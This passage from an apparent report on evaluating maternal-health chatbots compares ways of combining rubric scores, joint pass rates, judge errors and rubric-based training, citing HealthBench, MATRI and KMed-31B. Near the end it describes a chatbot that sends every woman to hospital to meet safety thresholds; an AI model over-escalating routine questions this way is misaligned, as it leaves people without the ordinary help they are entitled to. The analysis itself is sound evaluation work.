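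| Answer | Semantic accuracy | Readability | Register | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but dense | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B: easy, without danger signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: accurate, worded like a government notice | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D: accurate and plain, with several names for the rehydration salts | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

(None of the four varies a spelling, so the last column scores how consistently each one names things.)

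| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 | B, D, C, A |
| Average with 70% for accuracy, 10% for each of the others | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | D, C, A, B |
| Product of the four scores | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 | B, D, C, A |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | D, then B and C, then A |
| Minimum of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for the others | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | C and D pass |
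| Profile with no total | – | – | – | – | No order |

Answer B, which could lead a mother to keep a child with fits at home, ranks first under two of the rules and last under another. With equal weights, its easy wording makes up for the missing danger signs. Giving accuracy 70% of the weight, close to its share of HealthBench's criteria, fixes this, but Answer A then scores 0.88, only slightly less than D, even though many mothers couldn't read A.

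The choice of weights can also decide the winner without anyone noticing. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, B beats D when accuracy counts for less than about 29% of the total. Raising accuracy's weight from 25% to 30% therefore changes the winner, and few evaluators could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

Multiplying the scores heavily penalizes a very weak dimension, so A drops to 0.12. But it treats 0.5 for accuracy the same as 0.5 for register, and B still ranks first by a narrow margin. Taking the lowest score has a similar problem, because it ties B with C even though B's fault could kill someone and C's is stiff wording. The total also doesn't rise when a developer improves any dimension except the worst.

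Minimums give the most sensible result here because they can differ by dimension, but how well they work depends on the numbers chosen. If the evaluator raised the minimum for readability, register and consistency to 0.7, none of the four answers would pass.

A profile avoids these arguments because it shows every score. Someone still has to choose a chatbot, though, and without an agreed rule, readers will each use their own. Authors also choose which figure to put first. MATRI gives the 88.5% in its abstract and the 66.4% in an appendix.

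### Passing every test at once

Averages across many answers can hide how few are good in every respect. Suppose 100 answers are each given four tests, and 90 pass each test. If the same ten answers fail every test, 90 pass all four. If a different ten fail each test, only 60 pass all four. If the failures are independent, so that failing one test makes an answer neither more nor less likely to fail another, we would expect about 66 to pass all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

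We can't tell from the pass rates alone which of these is true. Failures may overlap when a topic is difficult, or when a chatbot works badly in a whole language. But they may also fall on different answers, because simplifying a text can remove content, and not simplifying it keeps it hard to read. Answers A to D are an extreme case of this. With a minimum of 0.7 for every dimension, three of the four answers pass on accuracy, three on readability, two on register and three on consistency, but none passes on all four dimensions.

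The problem grows with the number of criteria. If 97% of answers passed each of 13 criteria, the joint pass rate, meaning the share of answers that passed all 13, could be anywhere from 61% to 97%, and would be 67% if failures were independent. Evaluators can avoid guessing by recording all the results for each answer and reporting the joint pass rate.

### How judging errors compound

Each test also needs a judge, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the true joint pass rate is 66%, as in the independent case, and there are two judges. The first gives the right verdict 90% of the time on every test, whether the answer is good or bad. The second passes every good answer but catches only three of every ten faults, like the lenient model judge in the earlier example of 100 answers.

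| Judge | Right verdicts per test | Answers that appear to pass all four | Share of those with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| Equally likely to err either way | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| Lenient | 93% | 89% | 26% |

The lenient judge is right more often on each test, yet a quarter of the answers it approves have a fault. The strict judge wrongly rejects about a third of the good answers but misses few faults. Patients would be safer with the strict judge, though developers would find its results discouraging. Overall agreement with experts doesn't show how often a judge misses faults or reports ones that aren't there, so an evaluator needs both rates for each test.

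These calculations assume that a judge's mistakes on different tests are unrelated. But fluent writing may cause a judge to miss several faults in the same answer. People would have to check whole answers to find out whether this happens.

### The case for one number

A health ministry choosing between two chatbots has to rank them, and a published formula for a total score is more transparent than a committee's impression. HealthBench also has so many criteria that the judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out in the total.

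When a judge's mistakes lean in one direction, they don't cancel out, which makes totals hard to compare. Inspect Evals reran part of HealthBench Hard on 250 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, up from 2% in OpenAI's original paper, and o1 scored 18%, up from 8%. The smaller sample might explain a few points, but the change of judge is the more likely cause of such large increases. Two chatbots' totals are comparable only if the same judge scored both.

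The best reason for using a single score comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Four separate scores don't give an overall ranking of the answers until someone supplies a rule for combining them. The KMed Team at NAVER (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, used rubric scores in this way as part of training a medical model small enough to run inside a hospital. The model's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 23.80 to 51.48 when it reasoned before answering.

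The gain is large, but the score isn't adjusted for length. If the answers averaged 4,300 characters, OpenAI's length penalty for that test would subtract about 18 points. Training a model on a score like HealthBench's also does little to encourage plain writing, since adding another fact can raise the score more than explaining the last one.

Training a model to raise one total score can make it worse at skills the score doesn't measure. The KMed Team cites earlier work in which training with rubrics raised another model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its score on a test of medical knowledge from 22.41 to 17.55. The team instead trained separate specialist models, each with a reward suited to its task, and then combined them into one. KMed-31B kept or slightly improved its scores on four multiple-choice tests.

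### The case for minimum thresholds

Friendly wording can't make up for leaving out a danger sign the mother needs to know, so it shouldn't offset that omission in the score. Setting a threshold for each test prevents this. Developers can also see what to fix, because they know which test an answer failed.

Thresholds treat answers just above and just below the line very differently. If the minimum is 0.5, answer C passes on register with exactly 0.5, but a slightly stricter rater would have failed it. If ratings are as unreliable as those for communication quality in MATRI, many verdicts would depend on luck. Thresholds work better for tests with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether the reply is in the patient's language or includes every danger sign on an agreed list.

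A threshold for a whole chatbot also needs enough test cases. Suppose a ministry requires a service to escalate at least 95% of emergencies. MATRI escalated 131 of its 135 test emergencies (97%), but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The uncertainty is even greater because the 135 messages come from only 45 profiles in three languages. The ministry would need several hundred separate emergencies to be confident that a service this good meets the requirement.

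Safety thresholds alone reward excessive caution. A chatbot that told every woman to go to hospital would escalate 100% of emergencies and never give a wrong dose, but it would be useless to someone with mild back pain at 24 weeks, one of the cases MATRI's rules treat as routine. Evaluators can prevent this by also setting a maximum for false alarms and requiring answers to routine questions to contain the advice a clinician would expect.
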